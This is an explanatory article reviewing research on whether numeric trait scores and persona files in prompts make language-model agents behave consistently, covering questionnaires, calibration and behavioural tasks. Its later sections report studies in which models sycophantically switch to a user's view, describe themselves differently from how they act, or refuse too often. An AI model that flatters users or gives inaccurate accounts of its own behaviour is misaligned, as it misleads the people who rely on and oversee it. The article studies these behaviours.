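# Do Numeric Personality Settings in Prompts Make AI Agents Behave Consistently?

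## Personality dials, persona files and four meanings of consistency

People who build or study AI agents often want them to have particular characters, such as a patient tutor or a hundred simulated townspeople who differ from one another. The easiest way to do this is to describe the character in the prompt, the text given to the underlying language model. Some developers write trait scores, such as "agreeableness 80 out of 100". Such a score is a personality dial, a number in a prompt with which a developer tries to set how strongly an agent shows a trait. Others write a persona file, a text file that describes the agent's character and is loaded into the prompt at the start of a session. Neither method changes the model itself. How much they change the agent's behavior has to be measured, and the answer depends on which of several meanings of "consistent" is used.

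### How a personality gets into a prompt

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. In most products, the prompt opens with a system prompt, where the developer gives standing instructions about role, rules and tone. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program describes the current situation, the model picks an action (such as sending a message, editing a file or moving in a game), and the program carries out the action and describes the result.

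*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, is a simple example of this arrangement. All agents share one system prompt with the rules of the world. At every time step, each agent also gets its own prompt, which contains its energy, remaining lifetime, surroundings, messages, a short memory note and, in just a few lines, its personality traits.

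The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so when Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had a hundred agents play a cooperation game in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, they put the relevant history into the prompt at every step. Chat programs do much the same with a conversation. The character description stays the same length while the text around it grows, so it is reasonable to ask whether its influence lasts.

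Developers write the description in different ways. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) pairs a one-sentence definition of each trait with a score out of 10, 25, 50 or 100. Hishiki and colleagues list the traits as values between 0 and 1 in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The starter persona file for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, is the *SOUL.md template*, which has no numbers.

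| Form | What goes into the prompt | What gives the setting its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a definition (Cho and Cheong) | A statement that people high in agreeableness "prioritize harmony and positive relationships", then "Your agreeableness score is 80 out of 100" | A description of a high scorer; no description of a 50 |
| JSON value (Hishiki and colleagues) | An entry such as `"Agreeableness": 0.8`, next to the other traits | A note that 0 is low, 0.5 is the average for a typical human and 1 is high |
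| Prose persona file (OpenClaw) | "Have opinions. Disagree, prefer things, find stuff amusing or boring." | The wording alone |

Persona files tend to mix character with rules of conduct. The OpenClaw template has a section on "vibe" and another on boundaries, which includes a ban on leaking private things into shared spaces. It also invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, so the setting can change. Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md*, the documentation for a similar program, Hermes Agent, gives a sample file for a "pragmatic senior engineer with strong taste" who avoids flattery and hype. Hermes puts the file first in the system prompt, word for word, and then adds guidance on tools, memory, skills, project files and formatting. The documentation's rule for what belongs in the file is "if it should follow you everywhere, it belongs in SOUL.md", so the developers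 expect the character to carry over from one job to the next.

### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most personality dials use the Big Five, the five trait dimensions most commonly used in personality psychology. As Cho and Cheong define them, openness covers imagination and curiosity; conscientiousness covers organisation, self-discipline and reliability; extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness; agreeableness covers compassion, cooperation, trust and kindness; and neuroticism covers proneness to anxiety, anger and depression. Everyone falls somewhere on a continuum for each trait.

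Psychologists divide each trait further into six facets. Those of agreeableness are trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Two facets can call for different behavior in the same situation. For example, telling a colleague that a plan will fail is straightforward but not very compliant, and a prompt that says "agreeableness 80" doesn't specify which facet should take priority.

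A questionnaire turns answers into a trait score by averaging them. *Personality Traits and Further Training* used a very short questionnaire, in which people rate statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Three statements concern agreeableness: that one tends to find fault with others, is generally trusting, and is considerate and kind to almost everyone. Agreeing with the first indicates lower agreeableness, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6 before averaging. If someone answers 2, 4 and 5, the 2 becomes a 4, and the average of 4, 4 and 5 is 4.33 out of 5.

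Three items give a rough measurement. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to the items rise and fall together, was only 0.35 for these three. In a longer questionnaire, one stray answer affects the score less. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* uses a questionnaire with 60 items, twelve for each trait. To give a language model such a test, a program puts the items into the prompt and records the model's ratings. The result is a self-report, which is what the model produces when asked about itself.

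An agreeableness setting of 80 out of 100 can mean slightly kinder than most or kinder than nearly everyone, depending on how the dial is converted to a questionnaire score and who the comparison group is. *The way we look at an image or a webpage*, an eye-tracking study, cites a reference sample of about 2,500 people whose agreeableness averaged 3.9 out of 5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.6. If 0 to 100 on the dial corresponds to 1 to 5 on the questionnaire, a setting of 80 comes to 4.2, half a standard deviation above that average. A supposedly neutral 50 comes to 3.0, one and a half standard deviations below it, which describes a rather disagreeable person. Hishiki and colleagues drew their agents' values from a distribution with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so 0.8, the equivalent of 80, is almost two standard deviations above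 the average agent.

### Four things "consistent" can mean

Suppose a shop sets its customer-service agent to "agreeableness 80". The agent and all its figures here are invented.

The developers start with dose-response, which is how the measured behaviour changes as they turn the dial up. They run the agent at 20, 50 and 80 and count how often it grants a reasonable request for a late return. The rates are 30, 50 and 70 per cent, so the behaviour follows the setting. If the rate had stayed at 30 per cent up to a setting of 70 and then jumped, the dial would be working as a switch, and moving it from 40 to 60 would change nothing. Cho and Cheong tested for a proportional rise by moving one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten while holding the others at 50. They measured questionnaire scores rather than behaviour, and in most cases the scores rose with the setting.

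Next, the developers check whether what the agent says about itself matches what it does. With the dial set to 80, the agent rejects the questionnaire statement that it tends to find fault with others. But in the logs it blames the customer in six out of ten disputes, as often as it does at 20. The agent passed on late returns but fails here, and the developers could not have learned this from the questionnaire alone.

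Then the shop gives the agent a second job, bargaining with suppliers, under the same personality prompt. In this job, the agent makes no more concessions at a setting of 80 than at 20. This is a failure of cross-situation consistency, the degree to which one setting produces the same tendency in different roles, tasks and contexts. The shop can test for this by comparing settings within each job. Comparing concessions between jobs wouldn't isolate the dial's effect, because any agent will probably concede less to a supplier than to a customer.

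Finally, consistency can mean sameness over time. In one very long conversation, the agent grants 70 per cent of reasonable requests near the start and 45 per cent near the end. This kind of movement away from the character an agent starts with is called persona drift. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, separate the same two questions for people, using "stability" for sameness over time and "consistency" for sameness across situations. They add that the two cannot be fully separated, because time always passes between situations and no two moments are quite alike. The same problem arises in the shop, where the fall to 45 per cent may have little to do with the length of the conversation if the late requests were also harder.

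The order of the tests matters too. An agent can look perfectly steady across roles and over time even if the dial has no effect, because it shows its default persona throughout (the assistant character a model has when nobody has specified another). Steadiness therefore counts in favour of the setting only after a test has shown that the setting changes the agent's behaviour.

### What psychologists found in people

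Psychologists have argued about these questions for most of a century. Their usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. A value of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relationship, and +1 means that they rise together exactly along a straight line.

Early studies found little consistency in people's behavior across situations. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’* describes a classic study of 8,000 schoolchildren, in which those who readily inflated their own test scores did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts how Theodore Newcomb tracked 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s, recording behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

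Walter Mischel brought findings like these together in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Correlations between a trait score and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom went above 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Many colleagues took the book as an attack on the idea of personality, and the quarrel that followed became known as the person-situation debate.

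Seymour Epstein's reply, in 1979, was that a single act is a poor measure of a tendency, for the same reason that a single questionnaire item is. Moods, interruptions and accidents of the moment all affect it. Average over many occasions and these influences largely cancel out. A standard result in test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the effect. If single occasions correlate at r, and their differences are otherwise random, then averages over k occasions correlate at

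kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.3 and twenty occasions in each average, the result is 0.90.

Real data are close to this. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which people rated their current behaviour several times a day for some weeks. Their averages for one week correlated with their averages for another at around 0.9. Diener and Larsen had 42 students fill in mood forms at 3,512 random moments over six weeks. Single responses were rarely highly consistent, but the students' average levels of positive and negative feeling correlated at 0.79 and 0.81 across three-week periods. Both datasets are self-ratings, which is a weakness, though Diener and Larsen found that correcting for habits in how students used the scale changed little.

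Even so, Fleeson found that one person's behaviour varies more between occasions than people's averages differ from each other. *How Stable, Really?* reviews work by Fleeson and Gallagher in which the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Fleeson concludes that both camps were right, since the situation explains more of what someone does at a given moment, while traits explain more of how they tend to behave over time.

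Mischel accepts the averages but objects to stopping there. Two people can have the same overall level of aggression even though one bullies subordinates and charms superiors while the other does the reverse. The average leaves out this difference, which is the most informative thing about them. Mischel and Philip Peake observed college students repeatedly and found that behaviour varied a great deal between types of situation but was stable within a type. Mischel therefore looks for personality in the pattern of which behaviour follows which kind of situation. In the shop, an average over the support desk and the purchasing desk would give a middling figure for agreeableness that described the agent in neither job.

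How well a questionnaire predicts what people do depends heavily on the behaviour. In Fleeson and Gallagher's fifteen studies, where people rated themselves, trait scores correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with a person's average everyday behaviour. Questionnaires predict performance on laboratory tasks much less well. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-control questionnaires correlated at only 0.10 with tests of executive functioning, the mental skills behind planning and impulse control. Part of the gap may arise because scores on the tasks are often unreliable.

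A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to predictions that are right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, according to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder. Situations predict behaviour no better. When Funder and Daniel Ozer recalculated the results of famous experiments on how situations affect behaviour, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, the effects were equivalent to correlations of between 0.36 and 0.42. A later review put the typical situational effect at 0.21.

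### Why perfect consistency is the wrong standard

Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue. Funder uses this example to explain relative consistency, which is the sensible standard for a personality dial. In each situation, an agent set to 80 should be more agreeable than the same agent set to 20, even if the situation changes how agreeable both are. Fleeson is less confident that people meet even this standard, since correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 mean the order can change a lot.

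The experiment by Hishiki and colleagues shows why the level and the order need to be measured separately. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Agents cooperated 90 per cent of the time with no record of past rounds in the prompt, 26 per cent with one past encounter per neighbour, and 8 per cent with three, although their personality scores came from the same distribution throughout. The drop in the level does not show whether personality still mattered. In the runs with one remembered encounter, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55, so the more agreeable agents still tended to cooperate more.

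Some variation is also desirable. Mischel argues that people do better when they can tell situations apart than when they respond in the same broad way regardless of context. A shop agent that granted every request would be consistent but useless, because it would also grant fraudulent ones.

Some situations also leave little room for personality to show. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* uses the distinction between strong situations, where norms or conventions make nearly everyone act alike, and weak ones, where no such norm applies. A system prompt that forbids refunds after thirty days creates a strong situation. Agents with the dial at 20 and at 80 should both refuse a late refund, so a tester who tried only that case would wrongly conclude that the dial had no effect.

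The human correlations show what is normal in people, but they don't set a pass mark for agents. Most people score near the middle of a trait, while experimenters can spread dial settings across its whole range, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if the underlying effect is the same. Testers can also restart an agent from an identical prompt a thousand times, which is impossible with a student, and average the results to remove most of the chance variation that troubled Newcomb and Mischel. A gap between the support desk and the purchasing desk that remains after a thousand runs is a real difference in how the agent behaves in the two jobs.

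## Questionnaire experiments: does the number set the score?

The quickest way to test a numeric personality setting is to change it, give the agent a personality questionnaire and see whether the score changes. Researchers have done this with more than a dozen models, and the score usually moves in the right direction, but often by much less than the setting specifies. A model can also sometimes produce the right score just by matching the questions to the wording of its prompt.

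### Nine levels, written in adjectives

Much of the later work builds on *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). A revised version, which covers 18 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

Before trying to change a model's personality, the researchers checked whether its questionnaire scores were meaningful. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and eleven tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt, after a short invented biography ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"). They varied the biographies, the instructions and the wording of the answer options to collect 1,250 sets of answers per model. A program compared the probabilities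 the model assigned to "1", "2" and so on as the next piece of text and recorded the most likely one, so the models did not write the answers themselves.

The scores then had to pass several checks. Responses to items about the same trait had to be consistent with one another (reliability). Scores for the same trait had to match across the two questionnaires, and clearly more closely than scores for different traits. The trait scores also had to relate to scores on the other tests as they do in people, so that a model that scored high on agreeableness also scored low on aggression.

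The list of models that passed is now out of date. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o earned the top overall grade, with an average correlation of 0.90 between the two questionnaires. Six others did reasonably well, including Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, and three did poorly, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Seven failed, six of them base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B and about 0.8 for the chat version. Larger models also did better, but only among those trained to follow instructions.

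Serapio-García and colleagues set traits using 104 adjectives in opposed pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", and put qualifiers in front of them to make nine levels. Level 1 is "extremely silent", level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative" and level 9 is "extremely talkative". The prompts contain these descriptions but not the level numbers. A prompt for level 7 of extraversion reads, "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous."

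Twelve models took the 300-item questionnaire at every level. The researchers measured how closely scores followed levels using Spearman's rank correlation, which reaches 1 when a higher level always goes with a higher score, however small the increase. The correlation averaged at least 0.80 in eleven of the twelve models. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, nearly the full range of the scale. The prompts had fairly small effects on traits they did not target, although conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted somewhat.

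Setting all five traits at once was harder. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the average gap between scores at the lowest and highest settings fell from 3.67 points to 2.53, and in the small Flan-PaLM 8B the settings hardly made a difference. Developers face this harder task when they write a full personality profile into a prompt.

### Numbers in the prompt

Cho and Cheong tested actual numbers. Their short prompt defines and scores each trait, then tells the model that it is now an agent with this personality. A longer version scores the 30 facets in the same way, and a third combines the two. The definitions need as much care as the numbers. The long prompt describes people high in straightforwardness as accepting others' mistakes and trying to understand rather than criticise, but elsewhere the paper defines the facet as being direct and honest. An agent with a high score on this facet may therefore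 become less blunt.

Cho and Cheong ran their 0-to-90 test with three models, three prompts and two questionnaires. Of the 90 correlations between setting and score, 74 are above 0.85. Twelve of the 16 weaker ones come from a single model, LLaMA3-8B.

Openness was its weakest trait. With the short prompt, the correlation was 0.486 on the 44-item questionnaire and −0.235 on a 120-item one, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero with so few settings. The long prompt raised these to 0.823 and 0.893, but it gave correlations for conscientiousness of 0.700 on one questionnaire and 0.032 on the other. Whether the same setting seemed to work in the same model depended on which questionnaire the researchers used.

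Neuroticism moved in the wrong direction in one older model, Alpaca-7B. In a separate experiment, Cho and Cheong set one trait at a time to 100 and left the other four out of the prompt. With the short prompt, the other traits rose when set to 100, with extraversion going from 3.89 to 4.37 out of 5. Neuroticism fell from 3.01 to 2.73, and it also fell with every other prompting method in the comparison. Cho and Cheong suspect safety training, which discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. The problem did not affect every model. Neuroticism scores rose with the setting in their other three models, with correlations of 0.83 or more, and GPT-4o reached a median of 4.60 in the experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues.

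### The right order and the right value

A high correlation shows that higher settings give higher scores. It doesn't show that a setting of 80 gives a score of 80.

Suppose a questionnaire runs from 1 to 5 and the dial from 0 to 100. The score has four points to cover in a hundred steps, so on a calibrated dial each step should add 0.04. Now take a model that adds only 0.01 per step. Its scores still lie on a straight line, so the correlation between setting and score is still exactly 1. The reason is in the formula:

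r = covariance(setting, score) / (SD of setting × SD of score),

where SD is the standard deviation. If the score equals a + b × setting, with b above zero, then the covariance is b times the variance of the setting, and the SD of the score is b times the SD of the setting. The b cancels out, and so does the starting point a. Correlation is blind to both.

Here are three invented models, all with a correlation of 1:

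| Setting | Calibrated (1 + 0.04 × setting) | Flat (2.5 + 0.01 × setting) | Flat and high (3.5 + 0.01 × setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The flat model scores correctly at a setting of 50 but too close to the middle at every other setting. The flat and high model is almost correct at 80, so a developer who wants an agreeable agent and tests only that setting would be satisfied with it. At 20, the same model should be quite disagreeable, but it scores 3.7.

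Researchers measure calibration with the root mean squared error, a kind of average distance between the intended and actual scores that gives extra weight to large misses. If the settings are spread evenly, a model that scores 50 at every setting has an error of 28.9 points out of 100. The flat model's error is 21.7. Although the flat and high model puts every setting in the right order, its error is 33, which is larger than that of the model that always scores 50.

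Real models show the same compression. In the experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct had a rank correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 at "extremely" introverted to 3.10 at "extremely" extraverted. GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.97 for openness but scored only 3.38 at the highest level.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, measured both properties for the numeric prompts, using Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B. Depending on the model and on how they phrased the questions, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.94. The errors were 20.7, 18.0 and 25.4 points. These are better than ignoring the dial, but in the same region as the flat model in the table. (Random scatter could produce errors of this size too, so they don't prove that the models were flat.)

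The earlier results from Cho and Cheong look worse. They gave 50 agents random profiles for each combination of model, prompt and scale, and the errors ranged from 17 to 39 points. If the random profiles were evenly spread, a fixed score of 50 would have had an average error of about 28.9 on the 0-to-100 scale, and five of the nine combinations of model and prompt did worse than that. One of the five was Phi4-14B with the long prompt, even though its correlations were all above 0.8. Short prompts and a scale out of 10 tended to reduce the error, and the best combination, Phi4 with both, had an average error of 21.

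Cho and Cheong also tried to copy real people. Seventeen graduate students filled in the 120-item questionnaire, and each student's scores went into a prompt for an agent that then answered the same questionnaire. The agents missed their students' scores by about 1.8, compared with about 2.0 for random scores. If those are points on a 1-to-5 scale, a fixed score of 3 would have been more accurate than the agents, because it can never be off by more than 2 and most people score much closer to 3 than that.

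The problem doesn't seem to be what the models can express. Cho and colleagues also trained a small network, partly on questionnaire answers, to convert five trait scores into an input for the language model. On questionnaires left out of the training, the error fell to between 8.9 and 12.4 points, so the same three models can get fairly close to a target value, though not from a number written in plain text.

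### The middle of the dial

Extreme settings are the easiest to get right. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) described each of the five traits to GPT-4o as low, medium or high, in prose without numbers. They tried all 243 combinations and divided the questionnaire scale into three equal bands. Of the 1,215 resulting scores, 92.3 per cent fell into the intended band.

All 93 misses were at medium settings. The low and high settings succeeded every time, and the medium ones succeeded 312 times out of 405, or 77 per cent. No miss was more than half a point outside the band. But the bands are wide, and the most common score for a high setting was 5, the top of the scale. The prompt therefore works well for choosing between low, medium and high, but these results are little evidence of whether a developer could ask for somewhat above average and get it.

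One reason is that most personality words describe extremes. Rahman and Desai took their low and high descriptions from established lists of trait adjectives, but found no such list for the middle and had to build one from research on people with flexible or average traits. A medium score is also ambiguous. An agent can get a 3 by answering 3 to everything or by alternating between 1 and 5, and only the first looks like moderation. Without a prompt, Alpaca-7B scored 3.01 on neuroticism, but the standard deviation between its answers was 1.65, which is closer to the alternating pattern.

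Medium settings matter in practice because people may prefer them. 150 participants each planned a trip to New York with one of three versions of the agent, and the medium version received the highest ratings for intelligence and likeability.

Another approach is to have a model turn the number into prose first. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write system prompts for six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, at each level from 1 to 10. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, then read 60 of the prompts and guessed the levels. Their guesses were off by 0.99 on average, compared with 2.5 for always guessing the middle of the scale. A straight line relating the guesses to the intended levels accounted for 88% of the variation (R-squared = 0.88).

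So a model can put "empathy 3 out of 10" into words that people read as roughly a 3. But the raters judged the prompts, not the behaviour of an agent given them, and such an agent would see only the description, without the number. The experiment supports writing a description for each level, though it does not show whether a bare "3 out of 10" would have the same effect.

### How steady are the scores?

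A questionnaire can show that a numeric setting changed a trait only if the score stays stable when the setting doesn't change. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested this stability in 25 open models by changing details that shouldn't affect the answers. They put the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each, and they set the models' randomness to zero for these tests. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on the 5-point scale.

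Noise of 0.3 points equals 7.5 steps on a 0-to-100 dial. In the calibrated model above, moving the dial by ten changes the score by 0.4, so this noise could easily hide the change in a single answer. In the flat model, moving the dial from 20 to 80 changes the score by only 0.6. Averaging over a trait's items reduces the noise, as it does with people, but only to the extent that the errors are independent, which they aren't if one answer influences the next.

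The order of the questions matters only when the earlier questions and answers stay in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues asked every question in a fresh prompt, so their reliability figures don't include variation from question order. When Tosato and colleagues kept the history in the prompt, the four largest models answered more consistently and the nineteen smaller ones less consistently. Letting models reason before answering generally increased the variation because they arrived at different justifications in different runs, although several became more certain of each answer. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for example by replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", did not significantly change the variation.

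The choice of questionnaire adds more noise. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B scored 45 out of 100 for neuroticism on a 50-item questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 18 across variants of the questionnaire. With a 120-item questionnaire, the standard deviation fell to 9, but extraversion scores were no steadier. The phrasing of the request can matter as much. In *FATE-5*, OLMo-2-13B's scores correlated with the numeric setting at 0.94 when it had to answer with a single digit and at 0.65 when the question was conversational.

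Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. That goes further than their data, which are all self-reports and include no numeric personality settings. A more modest lesson for testing such settings is to use several questionnaires, shuffle and reword the items, and report the spread alongside the average.

### Do the questions just repeat the prompt?

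Even steady, well-calibrated scores may reflect only reading comprehension. The prompt for high extraversion contains the word "talkative", and the 44-item questionnaire includes the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A model can give the expected answer by noticing the match, which shows nothing about how it will act when nobody asks it to describe itself. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that the reliability and validity of the scores improved along with the models' results on reading and reasoning tests.

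Checking one questionnaire against another doesn't remove the problem. Rahman and Desai found that their agents' openness correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with two measures of self-reported creativity. Agreeableness, which in people goes with low aggression, had almost no correlation with anger (−0.03), while emotional stability had an almost perfect negative correlation with it (−0.98). This pattern would make sense if the agents' answers followed the wording of the prompt more than how traits are related in people, but the correlations alone can't establish this.

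The best evidence that the models do more than recognise paraphrases on a questionnaire comes from text they write freely. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under the same nine-level prompts, then scored the posts for personality with a separate program trained on real people's status updates. The intended levels and the posts' scores had average rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Questionnaire scores also predicted the posts' scores, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

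The reply is only partly convincing, because posts can echo a prompt too. "Depressed" and "nervous" were among the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's highly neurotic posts, and both are on the list of adjectives for high neuroticism. A program that scores personality from word use will detect these words whether the model is playing a nervous character or just repeating its instructions.

Copying is less useful when agents talk to each other, since each has to respond to the other. Cho and Cheong paired agents with different profiles for 20 turns and asked three language models which agent was higher in a given trait, or whether they were about equal. The models' answers were correct 35 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

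They also used these conversations to test whether the personality lasted. For each agent, they compared the tenth utterance with the first nine combined. Cosine similarity was 0.999 for all three models. Sentence-BERT, which compares meaning, gave about 0.5, and PersonaCLR, which compares linguistic style, gave about 0.8. Cho and Cheong interpret this as a stable personality expressed in varied language.

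Similarity between utterances is weak evidence that a personality setting makes an agent behave consistently. Two utterances can be alike because they are about the same topic, because the same model wrote both, or because the first nine were in the prompt when the model wrote the tenth. An agent that ignored its setting could therefore also produce similar utterances. The figures would be more informative alongside the similarity between agents with opposite settings, though with a cosine of 0.999 for every model, those agents could hardly score higher. Low similarity wouldn't be evidence against a stable trait either, since a trusting person says quite different things about dogs and deadlines. A more informative test would have raters estimate the trait from the last utterances alone and check whether agents with different settings can still be told apart.

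Human raters provide the strongest evidence that numeric prompts affect agents' behaviour outside questionnaires. For *FATE-5*, 59 people made 984 judgements of conversations between agents that used one of five methods, including numeric prompts. With numeric prompts on Llama-3-8B, raters picked the agent with the higher setting 73.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They also rated these conversations the most natural, far more so than those produced by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations directly.

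The effect doesn't carry over to every model, however, and a questionnaire won't necessarily reveal where it fails. OLMo-2-13B had the highest correlation of the three models on the single-digit questionnaire, 0.94. When three language models judged its conversations, they picked the agent with the higher setting 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about what a coin would do. (For Llama-3-8B the same judges managed 63.7 per cent, so they were less perceptive than people, but not blind.)

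All these raters judged how an agent talks, but an agent can sound accommodating without making any concessions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) tested traits with 8,000 questions about realistic situations and found that models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their decisions.

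## Behavioural tasks: does the number change what the agent does?

Behavioural tasks measure an agent's choices, such as how many cards it turns over, whether it betrays a partner, or whether it drops its answer when a user disagrees. Prompted personalities have had mixed effects on these choices. In one large set of experiments, the prompts greatly changed models' self-descriptions but hardly affected their choices. In several games, similar prompts changed choices a great deal. Most of these experiments describe the personality in words, so they are only indirect evidence about numeric settings.

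### Cards, confidence and moral dilemmas

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. It tested twelve instruction-tuned models, including the small Qwen2.5 1.5B, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The Columbia Card Task measured risk-taking. The agent chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones. Turning over more cards counted as taking more risk. To measure social bias, the researchers had the agent pair words for two groups, such as White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad", and scored how lopsided the pairings were.

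The honesty task measured how well the agent judged its own knowledge. The agent answered factual questions, half of them about invented things, and rated its confidence twice, once when answering and once on review. An honest agent's confidence should match its accuracy, and its two ratings should match each other. In the sycophancy task, the agent answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw the dilemma again, preceded by a user's opposing opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophantic.

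The expected direction of each link between trait and behaviour came from research on people. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) tend to stereotype less. Each model filled in questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then did the tasks. The tests used three ordinary system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repeats.

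About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5 per cent would be significant at the usual threshold, so the questionnaires probably carried some information. But 52 per cent of the significant associations ran in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50 per cent. Knowing how a trait works in people therefore didn't help predict the direction of the behaviour, so a developer couldn't have used the information.

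The larger models did somewhat better. Of all associations, significant or not, 64 per cent ran in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was statistically distinguishable from chance.

Nobody set a personality in this part of the study. The scores varied only because of the different system prompts and the models' randomness, and a narrow spread of scores makes any real relationship harder to detect. The 24 and 52 per cent figures therefore describe default personas, and are weak evidence about what happens when a developer raises a trait's setting.

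### Adding an agreeable persona

Han and colleagues tested deliberately set personalities by writing personas from trait keywords in three prompt formats from earlier research. They checked whether an agreeable persona made models more sycophantic and whether a persona with strong self-regulation made them take fewer risks.

The statistics run in an unusual direction. Instead of estimating how far the persona moved a score, the researchers estimated how well a score reveals that the persona was in the prompt. They used logistic regression:

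log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β × score,

where p is the probability that the persona was present and the score is in standard deviations. (The full model also controls for the language model, the randomness setting and the prompt variant.) A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β.

For self-reported agreeableness, β was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the prompt format, so one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, so one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.38. A reader could easily have picked out the agreeable agents from their questionnaire answers, but could have done little better than guess from how they responded to disagreement.

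The two sets of coefficients aren't perfectly comparable, because the questionnaire analysis included all six trait scores at once and the behavioural analysis used a single predictor. The effect on sycophancy was statistically significant with at least one prompt format, so a small effect that depends on the wording fits the data better than no effect.

The self-regulation persona gave a similar result. It raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking (β between −0.14 and 0.20). It also changed questionnaire scores for traits it did not target. Agents with this persona described themselves as much more conscientious, but less agreeable and less open.

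### How far the result reaches

The persona experiment used adjectives and similar keywords, so it didn't test whether "agreeableness 80" would change behaviour more or less than "kind and cooperative". It also paired only two traits with two tasks, sycophancy and risk-taking, which the researchers chose because they had already given the most counterintuitive results. It left out honesty and social bias. None of the models was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering.

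Human behaviour is also a debatable yardstick. Even in people, questionnaires predict performance on laboratory tasks poorly. And an agreeable agent has no obvious reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma. It could disagree kindly, which would count as a failure of the persona in this experiment but might be what a developer wanted.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human questionnaires with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing too often, hedging or adding unrequested detail. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their self-descriptions were consistent but matched their behaviour only on verbosity, so wording borrowed from human questionnaires does not fully explain the mismatch.

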